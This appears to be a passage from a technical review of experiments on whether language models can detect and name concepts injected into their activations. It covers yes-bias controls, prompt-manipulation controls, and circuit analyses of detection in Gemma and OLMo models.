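To find out whether the trace contained anything specific, they asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. The prompt gave a numbered list of the concepts and an option for no injection, and the model had to answer with a number. They shuffled the list between runs so that a leftover tendency to say "love" would not by itself produce the right number.

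They scored the answers with mutual information, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

I = sum over all i and j of P(i, j) × log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that the experimenter injected concept i and the model chose concept j. P(i) is the overall probability of injecting i, and P(j) is the overall probability of choosing j. If the answers are independent of the injections, P(i, j) equals P(i) P(j), so every logarithm and the total are zero. With two equally common concepts, a model that was always right would score 1 bit, and one that was right 90% of the time would score about 0.53 bits. With nine equally common concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

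The score rose from 0.61 bits without the document (0.62 in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' conference abstract) to 1.05 bits with it. This reduced the remaining uncertainty from the equivalent of a choice among about six equally likely concepts to a choice among slightly more than four. The highest score under any of the 24 prompts was 1.66 bits.

These averages combine results that differ widely between concepts. The table gives some of the results with the document. "Chosen" is the probability that the logit lens assigned to a concept's number at layer 62.

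| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average across all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model almost always picked "programming" when it was injected, but it also picked "programming" when many of the other concepts were injected. It chose "love" eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average, which is better evidence of a specific trace. Injecting "bread" left no usable trace.

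The score also makes the task easier in two ways. It comes from layer 62, before the signal fades, and the researchers removed the "no injection" option before calculating it. A model could score well while mostly denying an injection in its actual answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that improved the choice of concept also tended to improve detection, with a correlation of 0.68. The two larger models showed no significant correlation.

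The shuffled digits rule out a simple bias toward saying the concept word, but not a trace that is still active when the model reads the list. A lingering representation of love could draw attention to the line that mentions love, and the model could then copy the number beside it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing can use it to answer, not that the model monitors its own states.

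In this design, remembering a past disturbance is hard to tell apart from responding to a present one, because the model still reads the altered keys and values while it answers. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a neutral exchange after the injection, then restoring the opening exchange's cache entries to their normal values before asking about the injection. The only remaining trace would be in the cache entries computed during the neutral exchange, so if the model could still report the injection, it would be relying on a record stored there.

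## Detecting an injection versus naming the injected concept

In *Qwen introspection*, an experimenter adds a "bread" vector and asks a model what it is thinking about. The model describes the soft, chewy texture of a loaf. The author calls this regular steering, not introspection.

Lindsey's yes-or-no question about whether a concept was injected requires more than naming the concept, but the injected vector might also make the model more likely to answer "yes". A model could then answer both parts correctly without using any information about its own state.

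### Causal bypassing

An experimenter who injects a concept and then asks about it hopes to find this chain:

injection → internal state → report of that state

The injection could also produce the right report by a route that leaves out the middle step:

injection → report

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this second route in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. This route can also affect other kinds of experiment. If developers fine-tune a model to take risks, the same training might separately teach it to call itself risk-seeking. The description would then be accurate without depending on the model's tendency to take risks.

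A model can easily name an injected concept through causal bypassing, since a vector that makes "bread" more likely can supply the word directly. Morris and Plunkett originally thought detection was safe from bypassing. A vector made from text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection, so they saw no way for it to produce "yes, I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state. Lindsey valued the "yes" as a sign of metacognitive representation, while Morris and Plunkett value it more as evidence of grounding, which is a more basic requirement.

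A model steered towards the ocean might claim to detect a thought because the claim leads naturally to the ocean. This caveat was added after a commenter described a playwright who stands to win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" into a play about a neuroscientist. In one scene, the neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything. The playwright has the patient say "yes" so that he can go on to describe an aardvark.

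Lindsey reworded the prompt in response to this objection, so that Opus 4.1 could talk about a concept after either answer. The discussion under the post also includes a proposal for a harder test. The experimenter would tell the model that some trials contain thoughts about one concept, then inject a different concept, such as the ocean, and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Answering "yes" would lead to talk about the concept the experimenter named, so steering towards the ocean should, if anything, favour "no".

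### Does an injection make models say "yes" to anything?

A general bias towards "yes" would be a simpler explanation than the playwright's, because it requires no planning. It would also make detection much less informative than Morris and Plunkett hoped.

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) first ran Lindsey's prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. They then changed the question while varying the layer, the injection strength and the way they built the vector.

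| Question | Guessing | Best setting | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect a thought, and what is it about? | 0% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Did I inject this concept or not? | 50% | 60% | 19.6% |
| Which of these two concepts is it? | 50% | 55.6% | 24.2% |
| Which of these ten concepts is it? | 10% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| How strong is the injection (four categories)? | 25% | 70% | 18.3% |

Averages over all settings can fall below chance because incoherent replies count as failures. When the researchers injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

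Hahami and colleagues stress that their 20% exactly matches the figure for Claude, but the match is probably a coincidence. They sampled at temperature 0, which normally gives the same reply every time, and a revised version of their study lists only ten concepts, so the 20% may be two replies out of ten.

Their claim that the model can report injection strength has a more serious problem. The best setting fixed the strength at 9, for which the correct category is "moderate". A model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% at that setting, so 25% is the wrong baseline. To show that it tracks strength, the model would have to change its answers as the strength changes, and the 18.3% average is not evidence that it does. The revised version has a better test, in which the researchers inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection is stronger. The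 model did far better than chance for injections in early layers.

In the revised version, Hahami and colleagues also tested directly for a yes-bias. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They measured how far an injection moved the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, both when the question was about injected thoughts and when it was something like "Is the Earth flat?" They concluded that a general shift in the scores could fully explain the apparent detections.

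*Introspection or entropy?* applies the same idea to 14 open-weight models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. For each model it computes

score = (change in d on the detection question) − (change in d on the factual question)

The score averaged 0.013 across the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but individual models differed widely. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83.

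There is a good reason to compare logits instead of counting "yes" answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection raises d, the log-odds of answering "yes", by 4. On a factual question where d starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and an experimenter who counts answers will see no effect. If d starts at −2, as it might for a strange question about injected thoughts, the same injection raises the probability from 12% to 88%. The same arithmetic applies to Lindsey's control questions.

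The post's explanation is that injection makes models less confident, which pulls d towards zero from either side. On questions like "Is the Earth round?", some models did shift towards "no". Results were less consistent when the detection question was reversed to ask whether this was a control trial. Injection then pushed Qwen-14B strongly towards "yes", the opposite of what either introspection or a loss of confidence would produce. The post also proposes that once a model has said "yes", the still-active vector supplies the concept, an effect it calls concept leakage.

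In a further test, the question named a concept such as "oceans" while the software injected either that concept or a distant one such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the named one. These models apparently can't tell whether an injection matches a named concept, but the results pool many layers and injection strengths, which could easily hide an ability confined to a few settings.

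A *Latent Introspection* researcher commented under the post that leaving the injection on while the model answers adds a lot of noise. *Latent Introspection* avoids that noise by switching the injection off first, but answers to confusing questions still shifted in the study, so this doesn't eliminate the yes-bias.

Lederman and Mahowald provide a better reply. They asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B twenty questions whose answer should be "no", with 750 injected trials per question for each model. For each model, only one of the questions it had answered correctly without an injection showed a marked rise in "yes" answers. Qwen answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama answered "yes" in 11.2% when asked whether snakes have eyelids.

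Those rates count only "yes" answers, so they can stay low when the model strongly favors "no", even if injection makes "yes" more likely. Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens to follow the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) through the layers. This ratio equals e^d, so it can reveal a shift toward "yes" even when the model still answers "no". On the detection question, injection often raised the ratio to between 10 and 1,000 times normal in the middle layers, even in trials where the model went on to deny an injection. On the control questions, the ratio mostly stayed at or below normal, whereas a general loss of confidence should have raised it on both kinds of question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar and colleagues, also reports that no single linear confound accounts for detection in the open-weight models studied.

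Another way to avoid the yes-bias is to ask a question that isn't answered with yes or no. In a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Godet describes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. He reports that larger models do better. Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences in their revised version, and Llama-3.1-8B found the right one far more often than chance, but only when they injected the concept in the early layers. In a simplified version with five sentences, they injected at layer 2 of 32 and used the logit lens to find the model's top choice at later layers. It was the right sentence in 28% of trials at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing.

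A bias towards answering "yes" can't explain how a model identifies the number of the sentence where the injection happened. These results are good evidence that information about an injection's location can reach a model's answer. They don't show that the model knows which concept was injected, because the task doesn't require it to name the concept.

### Detection and naming in two larger models

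Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately, which Lindsey did not. They tested 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to grade the replies. The rates below are averages over injection strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Injected trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
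| Detection at the worst layer | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Correct naming at the worst layer | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

There were few control trials, so the zero false positive counts are weaker evidence than the tens of thousands of injected trials might suggest. A model with a true false positive rate of 10% would still have about a 4% chance of producing no false positives in 30 control trials. A rate that low can't account for detection rates of 54% or 32%. The detection rates also exclude incoherent replies, and Lederman and Mahowald kept some settings where coherent replies were rare. At those settings, the rate describes only a small and possibly unusual subset of replies.

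Qwen detected injections best at layer 30 and named concepts best at layer 70, which suggests that the two abilities are distinct. Llama did best at both at layer 30, where it named the right concept or a related one in about 41% of its detections (12.9 out of 31.7). Guessing among 821 concepts could not produce that rate, so information about the concept clearly reaches the reply, though how it gets there is disputed.

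*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* appears to contradict these results. In 400 injected trials, the model never met Lindsey's full standard of detecting and naming the concept in a coherent reply, and it made no false claims in 80 control trials. The author tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training.

The two studies conflict much less than they appear to. The failed replication injected only two concepts into a compressed version of the model, at layer 84 of 126, with further checks at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found almost nothing in that region either. At their 0.7% naming rate for layer 80, 400 trials would yield about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. The failure is therefore little evidence about layer 30, which the replication did not test.

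### Apples, prompts with the answer in them, and late guesses

Lederman and Mahowald use four experiments to argue that detection in these models is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that when a model names the injected concept correctly, it does so because the injection steers its output toward that concept.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses in the large replication, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The paper argues that if the detecting mechanism were sensitive to content, a model that missed "bread" should at least name something related to bread. In both models, the wrong guesses instead tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

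For Qwen, "apple" looks like a default answer. When the researchers told it to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% for the same instruction and gave a higher probability to "cloud", so a default answer doesn't explain why Llama says "apple", and Lederman and Mahowald offer no other explanation.

The grading also weakens the argument. The grader was told to be very lenient and to count any concept from the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so "loaf" would presumably have counted for "bread". The wrong guesses were therefore unrelated to the injected concept by definition. The low naming rate is better evidence, because it stayed below 14% even though near misses counted.

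The second experiment combines a transcript edit with an activation edit. Replacing "Ok." with the concept word did not produce false claims by itself, but when the researchers also injected the matching vector, the replacement raised the naming rate more than the detection rate at every layer. Qwen's naming rate rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Llama's rose by up to 9.3 and 7.8 points, respectively.

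Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that detection and naming use different mechanisms. They may be right, but writing the answer into the transcript would help almost any guesser, so the larger gain in naming isn't very surprising. The gain in detection is harder to explain on their view. With injections at layer 75, Qwen's detection rate was 22.7% with "Ok." and 34.1% with the matching word. It isn't obvious why a matching word would help a detector that is insensitive to content. Perhaps the model answers "yes" more readily when it has a candidate to offer. Writing "Trumpets." in the reply while injecting "bread" would test this, but the study has no such condition.

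The third experiment stopped the injection at the end of the user's turn, before Qwen began to reply. Detection barely changed, but for injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Much of the naming at those layers must therefore depend on the vector still being active while Qwen writes, which *Introspection or entropy?* calls leakage.

At layers 20 to 40, where Qwen detects injections best, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept. Qwen can therefore mention the right concept there without further steering, presumably because the key-value cache retains the information it needs. The experiment separates detection from naming most clearly in the later layers, where Qwen detects injections less often.

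The fourth experiment measured when the guesses appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. In many replies, it was clear from the first token whether the model would report an injection.

After writing forty-three words under steering, the model may be inferring the concept from its own reply, whereas the early "yes" comes too soon for that. Slow retrieval of the concept from an earlier state would also delay the naming, so the timing is consistent with the content-agnostic view but doesn't rule out the alternative.

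### Hands and other models

Because "Is the Earth flat?" is a very different question from "Do you detect an injected thought?", Lederman and Mahowald wrote controls that keep the structure of the original prompt. In these controls, the researcher claims to be able to give the model some experience, such as seeing images, touching things or having hands. The researcher says that this will happen on half the trials and asks whether it is happening now.

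In one of these controls, Qwen claimed to have hands 29% of the time when a concept was injected at layer 30 with strength 6. Crudely subtracting that rate from the 53.9% average detection rate at layer 30 would leave about 25 percentage points for real detection.

A researcher can inject thoughts into a language model but can't give it hands, so Qwen's greater reluctance to say it has hands can be read as consistent with genuine access. That reading may be generous, because a yes-bias would also depend on how plausible the claim is. An injection that makes Qwen accept an implausible claim 29% of the time might make it accept a plausible false one more often.

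The third-person control comes closer, because the claim it asks about is just as plausible. The researchers injected a concept into the model while it read a transcript of the original conversation, then asked it whether someone had injected a thought into the other model in that transcript, which contains no evidence either way.

At many layers, the model said "yes" equally often whether the question was about itself or another model, but at some early layers it said "yes" far less often about the other model. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model consulted its own state instead of drawing an inference that would apply to anyone. They later noticed that the third-person prompt was much longer than the original. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the detection rate at those layers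 was also low. Prompt length seems to have caused most of the gap.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried a short third-person prompt, asking Qwen about thoughts injected into a separate participant called "Chat". The rate of false claims rose well above that for the long prompt but often remained significantly below the first-person rate, which still gives some support to direct access. They say they are less confident than before, because the results change so much with the wording and a participant called "Chat" is so unfamiliar. Their caution seems justified, and it also applies to summaries based on the earlier version, such as the one in *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, where vgel, Vaněk and colleagues also describe their own study of cached injections.

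### Is detection independent of content?

The main evidence against the content-agnostic view comes from vgel and colleagues (the same team as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues), who found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list after the injection had ended. When it had to name the concept without a list, it made generic guesses, much as Lederman and Mahowald's models did. vgel and colleagues suggest that the model has the information but needs help to express it.

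They suspect that a single mechanism underlies both detection and the choice of concept, because the two tended to improve with the same prompts and to peak in the same late layers. They also have a different interpretation of the experiment with the concept word in the reply. In their view, the word, like the list, gives the model something to recognise.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of an injection persist in the cache. They deny that this shows what the introspective mechanism can use, since the remaining trace could lead the model to favour the matching number without recognising an injection. Most of the content might reach the answer this way, while detection might depend on a separate signal that carries no content.

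Both findings can be true. The choice from a list shows that a later computation can use information about the concept, and the "apple" answers show that a model can claim an injection while naming something unrelated. The claim that detection *never* uses content goes further than either result. It also needs a careful definition, because the models detect some concepts better than others. Qwen, for example, detected "effect", "statement" and "program" more often than most. These differences mean that the injected direction affects detection, but they don't refute the claim, because a mechanism could respond more strongly to some directions without passing on any information about which one it found.

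The evidence that one mechanism underlies both detection and identification is also incomplete. A prompt can improve both by making the model attend more to the altered part of the conversation, and the correlation between them did not appear in the larger models. The similar peaks in the late layers may only reflect where this model prepares any answer.

A more direct test would be to ask the model both questions about the same injection, using separate copies of the conversation that start from the same cached state, so that neither answer could influence the other. The experimenter would repeat this with many different opening exchanges while keeping the concept, the strength and the wording of the questions fixed. If detection and identification share a mechanism, the model should choose the right concept more often when it also reports an injection, but if they are independent, it should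 be equally accurate whether or not it reports one.

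## Whether models can tell an internal edit from a change in the text

A model that answers "Yes, I detect an injected thought" may have recognised an edit to its activations, or it may have noticed only that something is unusual. A standard concept-injection experiment cannot distinguish the two, because it has only injected trials, which involve both an edit and something unusual, and control trials, which involve neither. The prompt gives the model no way to report anything odd except as an injected thought, so a model that can only tell whether something is unusual will get the same score as one that recognises the edit.

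In May 2026, Singh and colleagues objected that nobody knows what the model's "yes" refers to in the standard design. They accept that the design meets the privileged-access condition, since the text is the same on every trial. To find out what the "yes" refers to, an experimenter needs trials on which something is unusual but nobody has edited the activations.

### A prompt that describes an obsession

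Singh and colleagues created such trials by editing the text, without injecting anything into the model's activations. In their "gaslight" condition, the user's message opens with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi", followed by the usual description of the experiment. They ran 500 of these trials for each of 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich and vagueness.

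They asked about these trials in two ways. In the two-way design, the model reads that the researcher injects a thought on half the trials, and it must begin its answer with a number that means "injected" or "not injected". In the three-way design, it reads that a third of the trials contain an injection, a third contain text meant to make it talk about a certain word, and a third are controls. It must then begin its answer with the number for one of these three types.

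On injected trials, the researchers added the concept vector only at the tokens of "Trial 1: What do you detect?" They tried several layers and strengths for each model and kept the most accurate setting. Injecting at the prompt alone had no effect on Gemma-3-27B's replies, even to neutral requests, so for this model they also injected the vector while it answered.

In the two-way design, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found in Claude, with very few false positives and a fair number of detections. Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. But both models also reported an injection on many gaslight trials, which had none. The table shows how often three other models answered "injected".

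| Model | Control | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma's results are the strongest challenge to relying on false positive rates. Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt described an obsession as when there was an injection to report. Without that comparison, even its 10.9% detection rate would look like real evidence, because it had no false positives on ordinary controls. Llama-3.1-8B reported injections about equally often in both conditions, but its false positive rate already makes it a poor match for Claude. Qwen2.5-72B rarely confused the two conditions, but this means little because it didn't reproduce the original effect at all.

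The three-way design includes a correct option for the gaslight trials, but the models still did badly. The researchers tried two wordings, a plain instruction and a conversation. With the plain instruction, Llama-3.1-70B was near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered "control" regardless of the condition. Gemma appeared to guess on both kinds of intervention. Llama-3.1-8B also spread its answers fairly evenly. With the conversational wording, Qwen2.5-72B answered "control" on every gaslight trial and on 91.2% of the injected ones.

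These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers with the conversational wording:

| What the researchers did | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" | Answered "control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |
| Injected a concept | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Added the gaslight text | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |

On injected trials, the model usually answered that something had happened, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. Singh and colleagues report that all the models that passed the two-way test failed the three-way one. They conclude that passing the two-way test is not enough to show introspection, though they don't claim that these models lack it. They think developers could probably train a model to tell the two interventions apart.

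### Is "injected" the wrong answer?

The gaslight text is a strange control because it describes a mental state. A model reads that it can't stop thinking about sushi, and then that a researcher sometimes puts thoughts into its mind. If it can only answer "injected" or "not injected", "injected" is not unreasonable, because someone has made the concept of sushi prominent in its activations, though by writing about sushi rather than adding a vector. The answer is strictly wrong, since the prompt defines injection as a change to the model's neural activity, but a careful person might make the same mistake.

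The text also includes an instruction to mention the concept in every response. In the two-way design, only a model that answers "injected" must go on to name the concept, so the instruction could lead a model to choose that answer even if it hasn't detected an injection.

Neither problem affects the three-way design as much, since a model that reports a prompt manipulation also gets to name the concept. But a reader with no access to the activations could classify every gaslight trial correctly just by reading the prompt. On the remaining trials, this reader would have to guess between "injection" and "control", and would be right half the time. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, the reader's accuracy would be

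(100% + 50% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 67%

Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in the table above is (66.1% + 40.2% + 27.7%) / 3, or about 45%. It answered "control" on 55% of the trials in which the manipulation was visible at the top of the prompt, so a large part of its failure has nothing to do with introspection. It may not have understood the options, in which case its answers on the injected trials are hard to interpret too.

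The same figures are difficult to reconcile with the explanation that Singh and colleagues favour, a general sensitivity to irregularity. With this wording, Llama answered that something had happened on 78% of injected trials, 45% of gaslight trials and 34% of controls. To produce this gap, a general detector would have to register a change in the activations as far more irregular than a string of commands to obsess about sushi. Llama's answers also contained a little information about the source. When it reported an intervention, it attributed the intervention to its activations 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after gaslight text. The difference is small and comes from a setting chosen for its accuracy, so it deserves little weight, but it would not appear if Llama completely confused the two sources.

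Lederman and Mahowald's results also count against a fully general detector. When they put an out-of-place "Bread." in the model's own turn, neither of their two larger models claimed an injection.

Injecting at early layers may have made the task harder. In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, and no model did best with injections above layer 8. The researchers recorded each vector at the concept word itself, and this early in a model the residual stream still mostly represents the input words. Adding a layer-2 "sushi" vector to a sentence is therefore close to mixing the word "sushi" into it, and later layers may have little information to distinguish the two. The search included some middle and late layers, which apparently gave no better accuracy, but it skipped many others.

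A fairer text edit would make a concept prominent without describing anyone's mind. The experimenter could open the prompt with two paragraphs about fermentation and crusts, measure how far they move the activations along the "bread" vector, and inject that vector on other trials to move the activations by the same amount. If a model reported an injected thought equally often in both cases, its reports on the text trials would be much harder to defend as reasonable.

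Even then, confusing the source would not rule out monitoring, as Singh and colleagues grant. Someone can correctly report remembering that a shop has closed without knowing whether they read it or heard it from a friend. A model could likewise register what its internal states contain without registering how the content got there. A model might also classify the source correctly without monitoring anything, by picking up some telltale mark that injections leave. The three-way test measures whether a report tracks edits to the activations in particular, which is what people claim when they say that a model is aware of being steered.

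### Repeating a line and naming a thought

Lindsey had already run a related test on Claude models. He builds his vectors from activations that ordinary text produced, so injecting the vector for "bread" might make a model respond as if the word were in the text. To check this, he showed each model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. He then told the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. A model succeeded on a given sentence and concept only if it repeated the sentence correctly under the first instruction and named the concept under the second.

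Across 50 random combinations, all the models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But the Opus models did substantially worse when he removed "Answer immediately" from the prompt. He treats the finding as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

These models kept a thought and a text apart, but they never had to decide where "bread" came from, so this need not contradict the gaslight results. The instruction determined what to retrieve, perhaps by bringing in either the early or the later attention heads that Lindsey proposes. Alternatively, he suggests, the two kinds of content may sit in the same layers but along different directions. He finds it unsurprising that such heads exist, but interesting that the word "think" in an instruction selects the right ones.

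Classifying a disturbance is a different task, because the model has to work out where a prominent concept came from. Someone with a tune in their head can read a letter aloud without singing, and can hum the tune when asked, but may not know whether it came from the radio that morning.

A model that can repeat its prompt could combine the two abilities by checking the prompt for "bread" and, if the word isn't there, concluding that the concept came from somewhere else. Opus 4.1 might be able to do this, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test it because nobody outside Anthropic can edit its activations. A simple version of the test would be to write "bread" into some sentences, inject the concept into the model's activations over others, and ask the model whether the word appeared in the text.

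The naming half of the experiment is weak evidence of introspection, because a model can pass it just by being more likely to say "bread". The copying half is better evidence, because that tendency did not affect the transcription. This result doesn't hold for every kind of edit, since Ou's injections, which covered more layers, made reasoning models misquote their own requests.

### Must the report be about the state itself?

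Even if a model passed every version of the three-way test, Singh and colleagues would not accept this as introspection in what they call the strong sense. That requires a second-order process, which they define as a computation about another of the model's own computations. Taking another computation's result as input isn't enough, because every layer of a language model does that.

*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* makes a similar demand on philosophical grounds. Someone who introspects has representations with explicitly mental contents. For example, they think about their belief that it is raining, not only about the rain.

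The threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagine shows how far a reliable report can fall short of this:

report an edit if ‖h‖ > τ

where ‖h‖ is the length (or norm) of the stream and τ is a threshold. Take the four-number stream used earlier, (3, 1, 2, −1), whose length is 3.9, and set the threshold at 6. Injecting the "bread" vector at strength 8 gives a stream of length 11.3, and the rule correctly reports an edit. At strength 1, the stream becomes (3, 2, 1, −1), which is a different state with exactly the same length, so the rule misses it. An unedited stream of (6, 4, 4, 2) has a length of 8.5, and the rule reports an edit that never happened.

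The rule responds to length, and it looked like an edit detector only because the experimenter's edits happened to add length. Testing it on long unedited streams and on edits that don't change the length shows this. The researchers propose testing any candidate mechanism in a real model the same way. They also look for signs that the mechanism generalises, so that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" responds to many kinds of abnormality. Finally, they look for signs that the rest of the model uses this representation as information about its own processing. For example, a model that detected a disturbance might become less confident in an answer it was working out at the time.

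A defender of the original experiments can reply that this applies a stricter standard than the experiments were meant to meet. Lindsey claims only a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness. On his account, the model's recognition of an injected thought need not capture the whole thought, and may represent only that the thought was unusual in its context. An anomaly detector that leads to an accurate report could be enough for this kind of awareness, whatever philosophers decide about what the detector represents. Singh and colleagues also admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because there is no agreement about what makes any state represent another.

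The reply is only half right. Lindsey's evidence falls short of the standard, but the standard is no stricter than his own definition, whose fourth criterion requires a model to represent its state as a state. He says he has not shown this directly. The functional claim is easier to defend if it is limited to some models being able to report some irregularities in their own processing, which is much weaker than the claim that a model knows someone edited its activations.

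### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma 3 27B

The two sides agree that behaviour alone can't settle the question, so it helps to look at what happens between the injection and the answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Macar and colleagues traced part of this process in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37, one at a time, and asked Lindsey's question. The model detected about 39% of the injections at strength 4 and made no false claims. This is far above the 10.9% in the gaslight study, which built its vectors differently and did not test layer 37.

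Each layer of a model has an attention part and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's stream separately. Removing the effect of the injection from any one layer's attention output made little difference to detection. Doing the same to the MLP at layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The researchers then used transcoders to break the MLPs down into features. A transcoder replaces an MLP and imitates its output with a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, so that people can try to work out what each one responds to.

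To find features that decide the answer, they scored each one by how hard it pushed towards "yes" over "no":

score = (the feature's output direction · the direction from "no" to "yes") × the feature's activity

The 200 features with the most negative scores are called gates. Many of them are active just before or during negative answers in ordinary text. Without an injection, the gates are active and the model answers "no". Injecting a vector reduces their activity, and so does injecting the negated vector, so a graph of a gate's activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

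One feature can't produce that shape from the stream by itself. The work falls to features in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection grows in one particular direction, and its output suppresses the gates. A simplified gate with two carriers for opposite directions shows how this works:

gate = max(0, 10 − 2 × max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, −s))

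Here s is the injection strength, which is negative for a negated vector, and the other numbers are made up. At s = 0 the gate's activity is 10. At s = 4 the first carrier reduces it to 2, and at s = −4 the second carrier does the same. The real model has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

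During an injection, the researchers reset the gates to the activity they have without one. As they reset more gates, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates their injected values on trials without an injection, the model falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the features that pushed hardest towards "yes" barely changed detection. So the injection seems to lead to a "yes" mainly by removing the "no" that would otherwise appear.

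The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Resetting all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled its activity, which confirms that they normally suppress it. But resetting the top-ranked carriers lowered detection only modestly, because many carriers each contribute a little and no small group is essential.

The gates' activity also helps explain which concepts the model misses. The model detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. The main gate tended to stay more active for concepts with low detection rates, but the correlation between its activity and detection was weak (−0.23).

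Macar and colleagues also tested whether a single direction that favours "yes" explains all this. They divided the concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and found the direction along which the two groups differed most. If that direction explained everything, exchanging it between the groups should turn detected concepts into missed ones. Detection of the often-detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%, but exchanging everything except that direction lowered it nearly as much, to 44.4%. They also took pairs of often-detected concepts and injected the differences A − B and B − A. A single direction could favour at most one of the two, but the model detected both in 23.3% of pairs.

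These experiments make it hard to maintain that Gemma's reports come from a simple push towards agreement, because the injection has to pass through several stages of computation before it changes the answer. But the experiments don't show what that computation represents. As Singh and colleagues point out, the circuit might be a first-order anomaly detector, and nothing in its structure marks an injection as internal. A carrier that responds to geological terms presumably responds to a page about granite as well. The transcoders are also only approximations and come from one model, and attention's role in passing the signal along is still unclear.

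### A default "no" that comes from training

The circuit depends on post-training. Gemma's base model claimed an injection on 42.3% of control trials and about as often on injected ones, so its answers didn't distinguish the two. The upside-down V in its gates was also much weaker. This fits the idea that post-training gives the model a consistent default of denying injections, which an actual injection can then remove.

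The researchers narrowed the cause down with OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The version that had only learned to imitate example replies still made many false claims. False claims nearly disappeared in the next version, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To check that DPO was responsible, they trained the imitation-stage model themselves in several ways and subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate:

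- Ordinary DPO gave +14.4 percentage points.
- DPO with shuffled pairs gave +0.6.
- DPO with the preferences reversed gave −21.8.
- Imitating only the better replies gave −13.5.

The comparison between better and worse replies seems to be what matters. The subject of the replies mattered little, since training on any one domain helped to some extent and no domain was necessary. Macar and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism by which general preference data produces a model that notices edits to its activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* proposed that the ability depends on Anthropic's own post-training. Macar and colleagues' result makes this less likely, since neither OLMo nor Gemma comes from Anthropic.

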